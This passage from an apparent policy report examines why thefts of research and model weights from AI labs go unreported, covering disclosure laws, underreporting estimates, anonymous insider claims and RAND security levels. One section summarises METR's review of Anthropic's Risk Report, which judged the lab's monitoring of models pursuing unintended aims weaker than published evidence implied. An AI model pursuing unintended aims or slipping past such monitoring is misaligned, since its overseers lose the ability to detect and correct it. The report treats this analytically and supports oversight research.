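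A federal AI law could change the state duties too. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the New York law as in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law to replace differing state ones. Officials in California and New York can accept a federal reporting rule in place of their state's if it is at least as strict. But Congress could also override the state laws with weaker requirements, which would leave labs with less to report than they have now.

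### The rules applied to three thefts

The table applies the rules in force in early December 2026, and the two that were not yet in force, to three cases. Two are the messaging intrusion and the chip-design theft, treated as if they took place today. The third is a hypothetical theft of model weights that injures nobody.

| Rule | Messaging intrusion | Chip-design theft | Theft of weights, nobody injured | Who gets the report, and how fast | Would the public see it? |
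|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach-notification laws | Only if the messages held listed personal data | Only if the files held listed personal data | No | The people affected; deadlines vary | Often, if many people are affected |
| GDPR | Perhaps, if the messages identified staff in Europe | Only if the files held such data | No | A national data protection authority, 72 hours | Not automatically |
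| SEC rule | If the lab is listed and the loss is material | If the loss is material to Alphabet | If the lab is listed and the loss is material | Investors, 4 business days after the company finds it material | Yes |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Only in anonymised yearly totals |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | No | No | No | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Only in anonymised yearly totals |
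| EU code of practice | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably, if the lab has signed | AI Office, 5 days | Not automatically |
| CIRCIA (not final) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | CISA, 72 hours | Probably not |

The SEC rule is the only one in the table that would require a company to tell the public about a particular theft of research. It covers listed companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, but does not cover a private lab until it sells shares to the public. The companies already listed are so large that few thefts would be material enough to require disclosure.

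The American laws written for AI would not require companies to report any of the three events, even confidentially. If a foreign government stole a lab's most advanced model, the lab could quite possibly keep the theft secret legally, provided it was privately held and had not signed the European code.

The lack of reports before 2026 is therefore almost no evidence of how many thefts there were. Now, a lab that has signed the European code and knows its weights have been stolen should tell the AI Office within a week, so the office's staff will gradually learn something from not receiving such reports. Outsiders will learn little, because they can't see the reports the office receives.

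### The argument over narrow and broad duties

There are serious arguments for narrow reporting duties. A company's first impression of an incident is often wrong, and a rule requiring it to report every suspicion would produce many false alarms. Google's software recorded about six million file transfers a day, and only a tiny fraction could have been thefts. Early reports can also make a serious incident look harmless. If Google had been required to report Ding's upload of 2 December 2023 within a few days, it would have described an employee who had copied some files, said he had no plans to leave, and signed a statement that he had deleted them.

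Public reports can also help attackers by describing how an intruder got in, at least until every company with the same weakness has fixed it.

Public disclosure can also harm an investigation, and under the SEC rule this could have happened in Ding's case. If Alphabet had judged the theft material on the day it found it, its four business days to file would have run out on 5 January 2024, the day before the FBI searched Ding's home and two days before his flight to Beijing. He already knew that Google suspected him, because it had cut off his access and taken his laptop. But he might have learned from a public filing how much the company had found, and he still had his passport. The rule lets the US attorney general postpone a filing that would seriously endanger national security or public safety, but somebody has to ask in time.

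Most of these objections concern publicity, and a confidential report to a regulator avoids them. Neither Ding nor other hackers would have learned anything from a letter to a government office. California and New York already keep their reports confidential, and the same secrecy would make a broader reporting duty safe. It is odd that legislators also limited the duty to incidents involving injury. That limit makes some sense if every report will become public, but much less if reports go to a few officials who are not allowed to publish them.

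Confidential reports would also help. Mascellino quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, as saying that "One organization's detection is another's protection". If OpenAI had reported its breach privately in 2023, officials could have checked its view of the hacker and quietly warned other labs.

False alarms are a better objection, since confidentiality does not prevent them. The usual answer is to start the reporting period later. Under New York's law, it starts when the developer has good grounds to believe that an incident has happened, so the developer would not have to report every odd file transfer. The paperwork is also light. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Companies that can afford to train a frontier model have a weak case for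 complaining about the cost of filling in forms. The complaint is reasonable when made about CIRCIA, which would cover far more organisations, some of them with little money for lawyers.

A broad confidential reporting duty would create its own security problem, because a regulator's file of recent break-ins at every leading AI lab would be a valuable target, and government agencies get hacked too. The duty might also discourage labs from examining their own logs closely. The deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, so if an investigator closes a case early, the deadline never starts. Google's investigator closed a case early on 8 December 2023, even though no reporting law gave him an incentive to. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring labs to keep their logs for a set period and inspecting a sample of closed cases, but such a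 law would be much more intrusive than a reporting duty.

Confidentiality would still keep the public from learning about individual cases. A yearly total would help a little, provided that it counted thefts of weights and research whether or not they had injured anyone. With so few companies covered, people would try to guess which lab was behind each number, and the labs would certainly object to that. Still, outsiders would learn more from "two thefts of weights and nine of research", published without names, than they can learn now, and the totals would be of almost no use to a thief.

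## How often breaches go unreported in other industries

Nobody publishes a count of thefts from AI labs, but outsiders have counted the victims in a few other fields. Police did this by reading a criminal gang's files, and statisticians did it by comparing lists of victims that different organisations kept separately.

### Ransomware victims who told the police

The most direct count comes from the FBI's infiltration of Hive, a gang that locked organisations' computers and demanded money to release them. In 2022 agents got into the gang's systems, where they could see whom it was attacking, and gave decryption keys to hundreds of victims. Becker's Hospital Review's *FBI aiming to protect, give “Ritz Carlton-level customer service” to companies*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, puts the number of Hive's targets at about 1,500. Most were US schools, hospitals and other critical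 infrastructure organisations, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, estimated that only 20% of the victims had reported a problem to law enforcement during the seven-month operation.

Wray gave this figure at a press conference while urging more victims to call the FBI, according to *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push* (Kochman, 2023). Hive had victims worldwide, so the FBI may have missed some reports to foreign police. Some victims may also not have called because the FBI had already contacted them with a key. The true willingness to report was therefore probably a little higher than 20%. All these victims knew about the attack, so the figure does not apply to undetected attacks.

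*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) found a higher rate for attacks on Dutch companies between 2019 and 2022, using a method that biologists use to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, release them and then make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Instead of catches, the researchers compared three lists of victims: police reports, the case files of a leading Dutch incident-response firm, and the websites where gangs name companies that refuse to pay. The lists contained 57 attacks on companies with more than 250 employees. From the overlaps, the researchers estimated that another 81 were missing from all three lists, so about 41% had appeared on at least one. The share for medium-sized companies was 40%.

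The paper's abstract describes these as the shares that companies reported to the police, but the shares also include attacks known only from the other two lists. By the paper's counts, the police knew of 48 attacks on large companies and 75 on medium-sized ones, about 35% of the estimated total in each group. Gangs had named the victim in 19 attacks on large companies, about 14% of the estimated total for that group.

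These shares depend on the statistical model. If the model allows for a direct link between police reports and the gangs' websites, the estimated number of attacks on large companies missing from every list doubles to 169, and the share on at least one list falls to about a quarter. Which model fits better depends on which of two standard measures is used.

Larger companies seem to report more often. Meurs and colleagues cite reporting rates of only 2.8% to 5.1% for Deadbolt, ransomware that mainly hit individuals and small businesses. They suggest that larger companies may report because an attack disrupts their work or because their insurers require it. Neither reason applies to a lab that can carry on as before after someone copies some of its research notes.

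### Spying campaigns with many victims

Operation Aurora is closer to the theft of a lab's research. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property. It said they had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in industries from finance to chemicals. Later reports put the total at 34 or more, including Adobe and Juniper, according to Datamation's *China's Aurora Attack Was Really a Counterespionage Effort*. Three weeks after the announcement, the journalist Kim Zetter described the 34 as still "mostly undisclosed" (quoted in Dissent, 2010, *Report Details Hacks Targeting Google, Others*).

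This case does not give an exact reporting rate, because some of the targeted companies may have kept the hackers out and had little to announce. But most of them kept quiet even though Google had made it easier to speak up by going first and a breach by the same attackers would not have made them look unusually careless. A lab that is the only known victim of a theft would have more reason to stay silent.

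The hackers behind the SolarWinds campaign, the subject of the 2021 Senate hearing, got in through Orion, a software product made by SolarWinds. The SEC later investigated companies that the campaign might have affected, and in October 2024 it charged four of them with misleading investors about what they knew. Infosecurity Magazine's *SEC Charges Tech Firms Over Misleading SolarWinds Hack Disclosures* gives the details:

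| Company | What it knew, according to the SEC | What it told investors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Two intrusions had taken gigabytes of data | Such risks were hypothetical | $4 million |
| Avaya | The hacker had opened at least 145 files in its cloud storage | The hacker had read a "limited number" of emails | $1 million |
| Check Point | Hackers had got in | Generic warnings about intrusions | $995,000 |
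| Mimecast | More about the attack than it disclosed | An account that minimised the attack | $990,000 |

Unisys, Avaya and Check Point learned of the intrusions in 2020, and Mimecast in 2021, according to the legal newsletter item *Enforcement* (2024). The SEC's account of what they knew came out three to four years later. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, according to Miller Nash's *Cybersecurity Transparency Under Fire*. Two SEC commissioners objected that the missing details were immaterial, according to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*.

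A rate can't be calculated from these four cases without knowing how many companies the SEC examined. But they do show that counting announcements can miss incomplete disclosures. Avaya and Mimecast had told investors about a breach, so a researcher would have counted both as having disclosed it, although according to the SEC they had left out important parts. A private lab has no such public filings for the SEC to check.

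### What share prices suggest about hidden attacks

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, used share prices to infer when managers withhold news of an attack. They collected 276 attacks on 156 American listed companies between 2010 and 2015. Companies announced 143 of these attacks before outsiders discovered them, or at the same time. The researchers counted another 47 as withheld because the company had known about the attack for at least two days when an outsider exposed it. Companies dismissed the other 86 as immaterial.

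Companies' shares fell by an average of 0.72% relative to the market in the month after they announced an attack, and by 3.56% in the month after an attack they had withheld was exposed.

The researchers used Ronald Dye's 1985 model of disclosure to infer managers' decisions from these figures. Investors cannot tell a company that has had no attack from one that is hiding an attack, so they slightly discount the shares of every silent company. The discount is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that a silent company is hiding an attack and *L* is the average loss from hidden attacks. A manager gains by announcing an attack that would cost less than the discount and hiding one that would cost more, so the worst attack that anyone announces should cost *p* × *L*.

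That cut-off is not visible in the data, but the average announced loss is. Amir and colleagues assumed that announced losses fall evenly between zero and the cut-off, which makes the cut-off twice the average:

*p* = (2 × 0.72%) ÷ 3.56% ≈ 40%

In the model, managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is about a 40% chance of a hidden one. The 40% is not the share of attacks that companies hide. Investors rarely suspect a particular company that strongly, since only a few dozen attacks a year became known among thousands of listed companies. If the model is right, managers usually do best by saying nothing.

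The 40% estimate is fragile. Without assuming that losses are evenly distributed, the researchers could establish only a minimum of 20%. Using the companies' own estimates of the damage instead of share prices gives 69%, but only 32 of the announced and withheld attacks had such an estimate. The 40% also depends on the average fall in share price after announced attacks, which is small enough to be due to chance.

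Investors' punishment of the concealment may explain part of the larger fall after withheld attacks. The researchers tried to isolate this effect by comparing companies incorporated in states with strict and lax reporting laws. Companies in strict states had withheld 11.8% of attacks, against 19.0% elsewhere, but the strict group contained only 51 attacks. The estimated effect of withholding was positive over a few days and negative over a month, so the test was largely inconclusive. Price falls may also be a poor measure of damage. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* attributes the short-lived drop after a company's first publicly disclosed hack to a burst of investor attention, inferred from Google searches.

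The gap between the two groups is more reliable than the 40%. Withheld attacks also scored slightly higher on a severity index, 4.9 out of 10 against 4.3, though the difference was only marginally significant. This is modest evidence that companies hide their worse breaches, which Mandiant's figures could not show, but it covers only hidden attacks that somebody eventually exposed.

Some traits associated with withholding attacks would also apply to a private AI lab. Companies that withheld attacks had fewer stock analysts following them, and a private lab has hardly any. Companies whose top executives held a lot of stock relative to their salaries withheld 33% of attacks, against 23% for the rest. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers traded on what they knew about withheld attacks, though less often where state law clearly required reporting.

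Technology companies, however, were more common among those that disclosed. Amir and colleagues also estimated that about 38% of attacks in the information industry, which includes software publishers, became publicly known, about eight times the average for all industries. They divided the number of publicly known breaches by the total in Verizon's annual reports, which collect mostly anonymous cases from dozens of security firms and other organisations. This is the closest estimate of how often attacks in the AI labs' own industry become public. It is probably too high, because the total leaves out attacks those organisations never heard about.

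### Stolen data for sale

A later test used evidence that did not come from the companies or their investigators. Thieves advertise stolen passwords and customer records on the dark web, a part of the internet reachable only with special software. *The Dark Web and Capital Markets* (Brau, Itkonen and colleagues, 2025) counted these offers each week for companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 2020 to early 2025. In the median case, offers peaked 16 weeks before the company disclosed a breach.

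The researchers then looked for similar surges at companies that had announced nothing. They counted a surge as a "shadow breach" if offers were more than three standard deviations above the company's average in at least three weeks out of four, with no disclosed breach within a year. They found 245 shadow breaches, compared with 215 disclosed ones. Shares fell by about 3.5% in the five weeks after a shadow breach began.

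Companies disclosed about a quarter of the breaches this method can detect (81 disclosed, 245 undisclosed). Counting all 215 disclosed breaches raises the share to 47%, but that comparison is less fair because only 81 of them produced a surge large enough to meet the definition of a shadow breach.

The true share may be higher, because sellers sometimes advertise old or invented data. Two of the five researchers also work for Cyber Intelligence House, which supplied the data and sells it to companies worried about such breaches. Some companies that disclosed nothing may not have known they had been breached. After adjusting for company size and other differences, the researchers put the chance of disclosure at about 42% for companies whose annual reports mentioned monitoring the dark web or similar precautions, and 14% for the others. They warn that this does not prove cause and effect, but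 it fits the idea that many of the undisclosed breaches were also undetected.

For disclosed breaches, shares fell by about 5% after the surge in offers but hardly moved after the announcement. The earlier stock-market study by Amir and colleagues may therefore have found only small falls after announced attacks because some investors already knew about them, rather than because the attacks were mild.

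Brau and colleagues also found long delays among companies that did disclose. When criminals stole the data of 30 listed companies through MOVEit, a file-transfer service, the first to disclose took four to five months, and the most common delay was more than a year. In a wider set of breaches for which companies gave dates, they took an average of 42 days to discover the breach and another 89 to disclose it.

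Researchers in Australia studied companies' breach notices to American state attorneys general and found that the time between attack and report grew significantly longer after 2017, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*. This makes it more likely that AI labs' disclosure lags seem to have fallen mostly because the slower disclosures have not happened yet.

### Surveys of the people who would know

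A survey can uncover breaches that never became public, if respondents know about them and answer honestly. *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime* (Bellert, Günster and Kozbur, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by Keeper Security in which 48% of participants said that nobody had reported incidents to the authorities, and 41% said that nobody had reported them even internally. Keeper sells password-management software, so it benefits if companies believe that breaches are common and badly handled.

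The 41% is the more worrying figure for AI labs because it suggests that security teams often don't tell others in their organization about incidents. The answers don't show whether staff kept quiet because they feared their managers or because the incidents were trivial.

Statistics Netherlands, a government agency with no product to sell, surveys about 20,000 companies a year. Of the large companies that had suffered a ransomware attack in 2021 or 2022, 48% said they had told the police, well above the 35% implied by the overlapping lists. Some respondents may have said this to sound responsible, but the two sources also cover different years and define an attack differently. One employee usually answers such surveys for the whole company and may not know whether the lawyers decided to report an attack. In one business survey that Meurs and colleagues cite, almost 31% of the companies that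 had suffered an attack answered "don't know" or did not answer.

Some estimates of reporting are much lower. Bellert and colleagues cite a 2015 US Justice Department estimate that victims report only 15% of cyber incidents. In their own preliminary draft, they used police records from two Swiss cantons to estimate that more than 99% of cybercrime against companies is missing from those records. They inferred that between 2.4% and 17.9% of companies suffer an incident in a given month. At the top of that range, the average company would have about two incidents a year, whereas Meurs and colleagues put the risk of a ransomware attack on a large Dutch company at 1.3% a year. The two estimates are compatible only if most of the Swiss incidents were minor, so the 99% figure is a poor guide to how often serious thefts go unreported.

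### Intrusions that outsiders notice first

All the reporting rates above cover only attacks that somebody noticed. Mandiant found that outsiders were the first to notice 34% of cases, but this figure understates how much a lab depends on outsiders because the total includes ransomware cases. Attackers told the victim in 44% of ransomware cases, against 14% of all cases. If only ransomware gangs announced themselves, ransomware made up about a third of all cases. In the rest, victims would have found 57% of the intrusions themselves and heard about the other 43% from outsiders.

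Victims detect at most 57% of quiet intrusions, because that figure leaves out the intrusions nobody has found. Victims also seem to be getting better at detection, since the overall share of intrusions they found themselves rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2025. Part of that rise could come from a change in which companies hired Mandiant.

In 2013, federal agents notified more than 3,000 companies of breaches, while the sample that Amir and colleagues collected contained just 50 attacks from that year. The ratio of sixty to one exaggerates the gap, because the sample covered only listed companies and the agents also notified private ones. Even so, most of those notifications probably didn't lead to a public announcement.

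Poor records can keep a breach from being reported even after a company has noticed it. Australia's privacy regulator said that several companies hit by ransomware had decided they had nothing to report because of a "lack of evidence" that anyone had accessed or taken their data, according to *Australia has a cybercrime under-reporting problem*. A lab that deletes its logs after 90 days could conclude the same about an intrusion that began a year earlier. Poor logs can also lead to over-reporting, because a company may have to assume the worst and disclose a larger theft than occurred, Mandiant warns.

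### Stolen trade secrets

Trade secret theft is the closest match to the Google case and the hardest kind of breach to measure, because spies have no reason to advertise stolen files publicly. Prosecutions cannot be used to calculate a reporting rate either, because they leave out every theft that a company missed or kept quiet.

Few thefts of intellectual property appear even in the data on listed companies. Of the 276 attacks that Amir and colleagues studied, 206 exposed confidential records such as card numbers, passwords or medical files. Thefts of intellectual property fell into a category of 58 that also included attacks meant to knock a service offline, so they made up at most about a fifth of the sample, and probably much less. This could be because hackers seldom steal research from listed companies or because the public seldom hears about it. The silence of many technology companies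 hit in Operation Aurora makes the second explanation more plausible.

In *Operation Shady RAT* (2011), an investigator at the security company McAfee wrote that hackers had compromised, or soon would compromise, every company of significant size with valuable trade secrets, with "the great majority of the victims rarely discovering the intrusion or its impact". Nobody could check such a sweeping claim, and McAfee sold protection against these attacks. The investigator also mentioned having worked on many intrusions that had never become public. This first-hand account deserves more weight, although the investigator didn't say how many there were.

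### Which figures apply to AI labs

Most of these figures probably overstate how often the theft of a lab's research would become known. The table shows whether each figure is likely to be too high or too low for a case in which a hacker copies research from a private lab.

| Source | Figure | What it measures | Likely error for stolen research |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI estimate for Hive | About 20% | Ransomware victims who told the authorities | Unclear: labs are larger than many of these victims, but would have less need of help |
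| Meurs and colleagues, police reports | About 35% | Attacks on large and medium-sized companies that the police knew about | Too high, because nothing has stopped working |
| Meurs and colleagues, gangs' websites | About 14% | Attacks on large companies that the attackers made public | Far too high, because spies stay silent |
| Amir and colleagues | About 38% | Attacks in the information industry that became public | Too high, because many involved customers' data |
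| Brau and colleagues | About 25% | Breaches visible on the dark web that companies disclosed | Too high, because most disclosures went to state attorneys general under laws on personal data |
| Mandiant | At most 57% | Intrusions without a ransom note that victims found themselves | Too high, because it omits intrusions that nobody found |

The fame of AI labs makes their breaches more likely to become public. Reporters follow the labs much more closely than they follow a school that paid off Hive, and lab employees have strong views about safety and sometimes talk to the press. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI became public this way, but none of these studies measures how often that happens.

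The studies are least useful for insider theft, because none of them estimated how often companies report an employee who copies files. A lab may be more willing to call the police when it can name the suspect, as Google did in 2024 and OpenAI did in 2026. But any theft that a lab settled privately would be missing from these figures.

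## What employees and outside reviewers say about hidden incidents

If a lab settled a theft privately, the engineer who found it in the logs would still know about it, as would the managers who decided what to do and perhaps a colleague who heard the story. Two people who knew about the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI were the Times's main source on it.

The value of a witness's account depends largely on what the witness could have seen, but also on what they stand to gain and whether anyone independent has confirmed the claim. Someone on the security team can describe a breach first-hand, whereas a researcher elsewhere in the company usually knows only gossip and what managers announced. Neither can report a theft that the lab never noticed, but an intelligence officer might if the stolen files turned up abroad. By these standards, most of the public testimony about hidden thefts from AI labs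 is rather weak, though a few items are hard to dismiss.

### Gladstone AI's interviews

The most alarming claims come from Gladstone AI, a firm that writes reports on AI safety and briefs US government officials. It had four staff when the State Department commissioned a study from it in 2022 (GZERO Media, *Avoiding extinction*) for $250,000 (Krietzberg, 2024, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*). Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people, including researchers and executives at the leading labs (VentureBeat, *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*). The finished study, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), carries a notice at the front that its views are not the State Department's.

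The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who co-wrote that report, published a second one a year later, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). It draws on interviews with over 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and former special forces operators. The table lists the main claims about security failures from both investigations. None of the witnesses is named. The data centre claim comes from TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

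| Claim | Who made it | How the witness could know |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models | Lab insiders, interviewed between 2022 and early 2024 | Not explained |
| OpenAI left two flaws open for months that together would have let someone reach and remove its weights | A former OpenAI researcher | Knew of one flaw and later learned of the other, which hired attackers had found |
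| Unpublished Google research reached China and became widely available to university students there | A former senior intelligence official | Possibly from government files |
| Attackers stole intellectual property from an AI data centre of a top US technology company | National security officials or data-centre operators | Possibly first-hand |
| China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading labs severely | A former defence official who had worked in counterintelligence | Professional judgment |

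No lab or government agency is publicly known to have confirmed any of these.

The claim about weights would matter most if true, because none of the nine cases compared earlier is known to have involved stolen weights. It is also the least well supported. Harris and Harris don't say how many insiders made it, which labs they worked for, or how they knew. Lab employees could know about such thefts only if their lab had detected them or the government had told the lab. The insiders may have seen poor security and assumed that weights had been stolen. One researcher described a running joke among colleagues that theirs was really China's top AI lab, since "probably all of our [stuff]" was under surveillance. The word "probably" suggests suspicion rather than knowledge of a particular theft.

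The brothers wrote that later public cases had justified the insiders' concerns, but the cases they cited don't confirm this. One was the phishing campaign against OpenAI's staff, which the company says its controls stopped. They also said Linwei Ding had passed Google's secrets to Chinese firms, but prosecutors at his trial offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anybody. Another case was the theft of a cryptographic key from Microsoft, which gave Chinese hackers access to customers' cloud data. These cases are good evidence that Chinese hackers and start-ups want American technology, but none of them involved the theft of model weights.

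The former OpenAI researcher is a better witness because the account names the company and describes two specific flaws. The first could have given people access to the weights of OpenAI's most valuable model. The second, in the researcher's assessment, would have let any employee copy weights from the lab's servers undetected. Hired attackers had found this second flaw, and it was recorded in internal documents and on Slack. The researcher said that security staff and managers knew about both flaws, but the researcher didn't know whether OpenAI ever fixed them.

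This testimony suggests that a theft was possible, but doesn't show that one happened. If the researcher was right that the copying would have left no trace, OpenAI itself might not know whether anyone had done it. Harris and Harris argued that China probably knew of the flaws too, since they had heard about them themselves. That doesn't follow, because a worried researcher had a good reason to tell Gladstone but not a Chinese spy. Harris and Harris also blacked out what the first flaw was, so outside experts cannot judge how serious it was.

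The intelligence official is the only witness in the table who describes stolen research being found with whoever received it, which is how a theft that Google had missed might come to light. But unpublished research also spreads innocently, when researchers send drafts to colleagues or when former interns talk about their work, and the official's account, as the brothers report it, doesn't establish how this research left Google.

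In 2020, when Harris and Harris were still independent researchers, people were already giving them updates on labs' confidential training runs. No hacker was involved, and perhaps no lab would have called it a breach. But their account is firsthand, which makes it more credible than most of what they heard from others.

### Criticism of the anonymous sources

Gladstone refused to link its findings to named labs because it wanted to protect its sources, according to The Washington Times (2024). That was probably necessary to get anyone to talk, but it means no lab can answer a specific accusation and no reporter can check one. Each lab can also easily ignore an allegation against "some top labs".

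The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, wrote in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) that Gladstone's first report would not persuade an informed sceptic because Gladstone "did not present their findings in a way that should be found convincing." His criticism carries some weight because he already believed most of what Gladstone found. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats."

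Other critics criticized the authors' outlook. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* likened the first report's proposals to those of effective altruism, a movement whose members worry greatly about AI catastrophes. The resemblance has little bearing on whether a lab employee told the truth about a security flaw, though it may be a reason to doubt the proposals.

Gladstone's commercial interest is more relevant. The firm advises the government on AI and national security, and it ended several of its 2025 recommendations with an offer to brief officials in private. Such advice is worth more when the labs' security looks worse. In a statement published by Gladstone AI, Edouard Harris said that the firm began with some scepticism about regulating AI and that the insiders changed its mind. That may be true, but the firm was promoting its own policy guide to Congress and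 would probably have said so either way.

### Whether the labs could keep a capable thief out

Claims of regular theft would be much less plausible if the labs had excellent security. The usual standard for judging that security is a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues on protecting model weights. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, the researchers identified 38 distinct kinds of attack, estimated how feasible each was for different attackers, and defined five security levels. A lab at level 1 can stop amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a leading state's hackers when the lab is one of their top priorities.

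Level 5 requires a lab to keep its weights on a completely isolated network, disable most communication in the hardware itself and inspect devices routinely. A former Mossad cyber operative told Harris and Harris that meeting this standard would be "really hard."

The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading labs were just finishing level 2 on RAND's scale and moving towards a solid level 3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on some of level 4. No lab had published its level, and the speaker presented this as a personal estimate. If the estimate was right, a determined state could probably have got into any of these labs, and a careful insider into many. Several researchers told Harris and Harris in 2025 that lab security had improved somewhat over the previous year but was still completely inadequate against states.

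In RAND's newest assessment of how to protect research secrets, from 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most leading developers "might already" have the measures required at the lower security levels, which suggests they had not checked. Level 3 adds formal rules for classifying data, programmes to catch disloyal insiders, and internal barriers between networks. They thought labs could probably start on these measures now. Labs might not be able to reach levels 4 and 5 without government help, and those levels would restrict researchers' travel and conversations. The experts they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the least skilled.

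There is little sign that any lab has reached level 5, the top of RAND's security scale. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which aims to turn that level into detailed requirements for data centres, came out only recently.

The labs probably could not have reliably kept out a capable state at any time since 2023. This makes the insiders' suspicions reasonable, but it doesn't show how many thefts occurred. It also weakens the labs' defense that staff would have spoken up by now if states had been stealing their weights, because the staff may never have noticed any thefts.

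### METR and the evidence Anthropic withheld

Outside reviewers, like anonymous employees, can see a lab's private evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), whose public version omits some material. In one part, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims it never intended. That part concerns misbehaving models rather than intruders, so the review is not evidence of a hidden breach. It is relevant here because the reviewers could compare what Anthropic had published with what it had withheld.

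*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable an impression, even if every sentence in it was true.

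This is only one case. Withheld evidence can also be reassuring, since a lab may want to hide its best defences. But a lab writing about its own security has much the same reasons to remove embarrassing examples, and outsiders cannot tell from a redacted page which kind of evidence is missing.

The reviewers' independence was limited because they had only Anthropic's report to go on, and the company had the right to redact or veto their review. They wrote that Anthropic made no redactions and that its comments led only to minor changes, none of which affected their conclusions. METR got better terms for a second review, which covered the part about AI doing AI research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive private data. It could still redact the review, but METR could tell readers if it had done so and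 whether the findings depended on the missing material, which would make any redaction much less misleading.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra says readers could then form their own views and tell a rigorous reviewer from a friendly one, but concedes that some redaction is unavoidable to protect companies' intellectual property.

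The same arrangement could work for security breaches. A reviewer could read a lab's incident records, publish the number of thefts, and note anything the lab had removed. METR's reviews were not designed for this. Anthropic's long report covers the security of model weights in less than a page, as one of several barriers against a misbehaving model. Commercial auditors who certify a company's security for its customers may see incident records, but they normally report in confidence.

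### Why so few employees speak

Lab employees generally sign confidentiality agreements, which would usually cover the details of a break-in. Some labs have gone further, including OpenAI, which until May 2024 asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Its documents said those who refused could lose their shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner was one of the few known to have refused. After the press exposed the practice, OpenAI dropped it and said it had never taken anyone's vested shares.

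In July 2024, according to the Washington Post, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that the company's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids hindering people from reporting possible securities violations to the commission, which has enforced the rule against private companies too. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit terms.

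Talking is still risky for employees after a lab removes a contract clause. If only a handful of people know about a breach, a leak points to one of them. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Many employees also depend on their employer for the right to live in the United States. A senior researcher at one leading lab said well over half of its researchers were foreign-born. Harris and Harris treat this as a spying risk, but it also means some of the best-placed witnesses could lose their visas along with their jobs.

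American law now protects some witnesses:

- Federal trade secret law lets a person disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. An OpenAI employee could probably have relied on this in 2023 to tell the FBI about the hacker. It is a shield against liability for revealing the secret, and does not by itself stop an employer from firing someone.
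- California's Senate Bill 53 forbids labs to punish certain employees for warning the authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. It covers only staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. A theft of chip designs would not qualify. A theft of weights might, particularly if it revealed that the lab had lied about its published security measures.
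- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, which could include hiding a serious theft. This may soon matter more, because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes.

None of these laws gives employees a general right to talk to reporters, which is how the public learned of the 2023 intrusion. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI employees who report security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, even if no law had been broken. Like the existing laws, it covers reports to the authorities, Congress and managers rather than to the press.

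### The labs' reasons for secrecy

Labs tend to answer accusations about their security in general terms. OpenAI did so with Aschenbrenner's accusations and Anthropic with Cathedral's, and neither company published the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether the accusations were true.

Labs have a serious reason to keep incidents secret, because details of their alarms and unfixed flaws would help future thieves. Their strongest critics accept this argument. Harris and Harris redacted large parts of their own report, and randomised the length of the redactions, after operators showed them how an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for more than six months.

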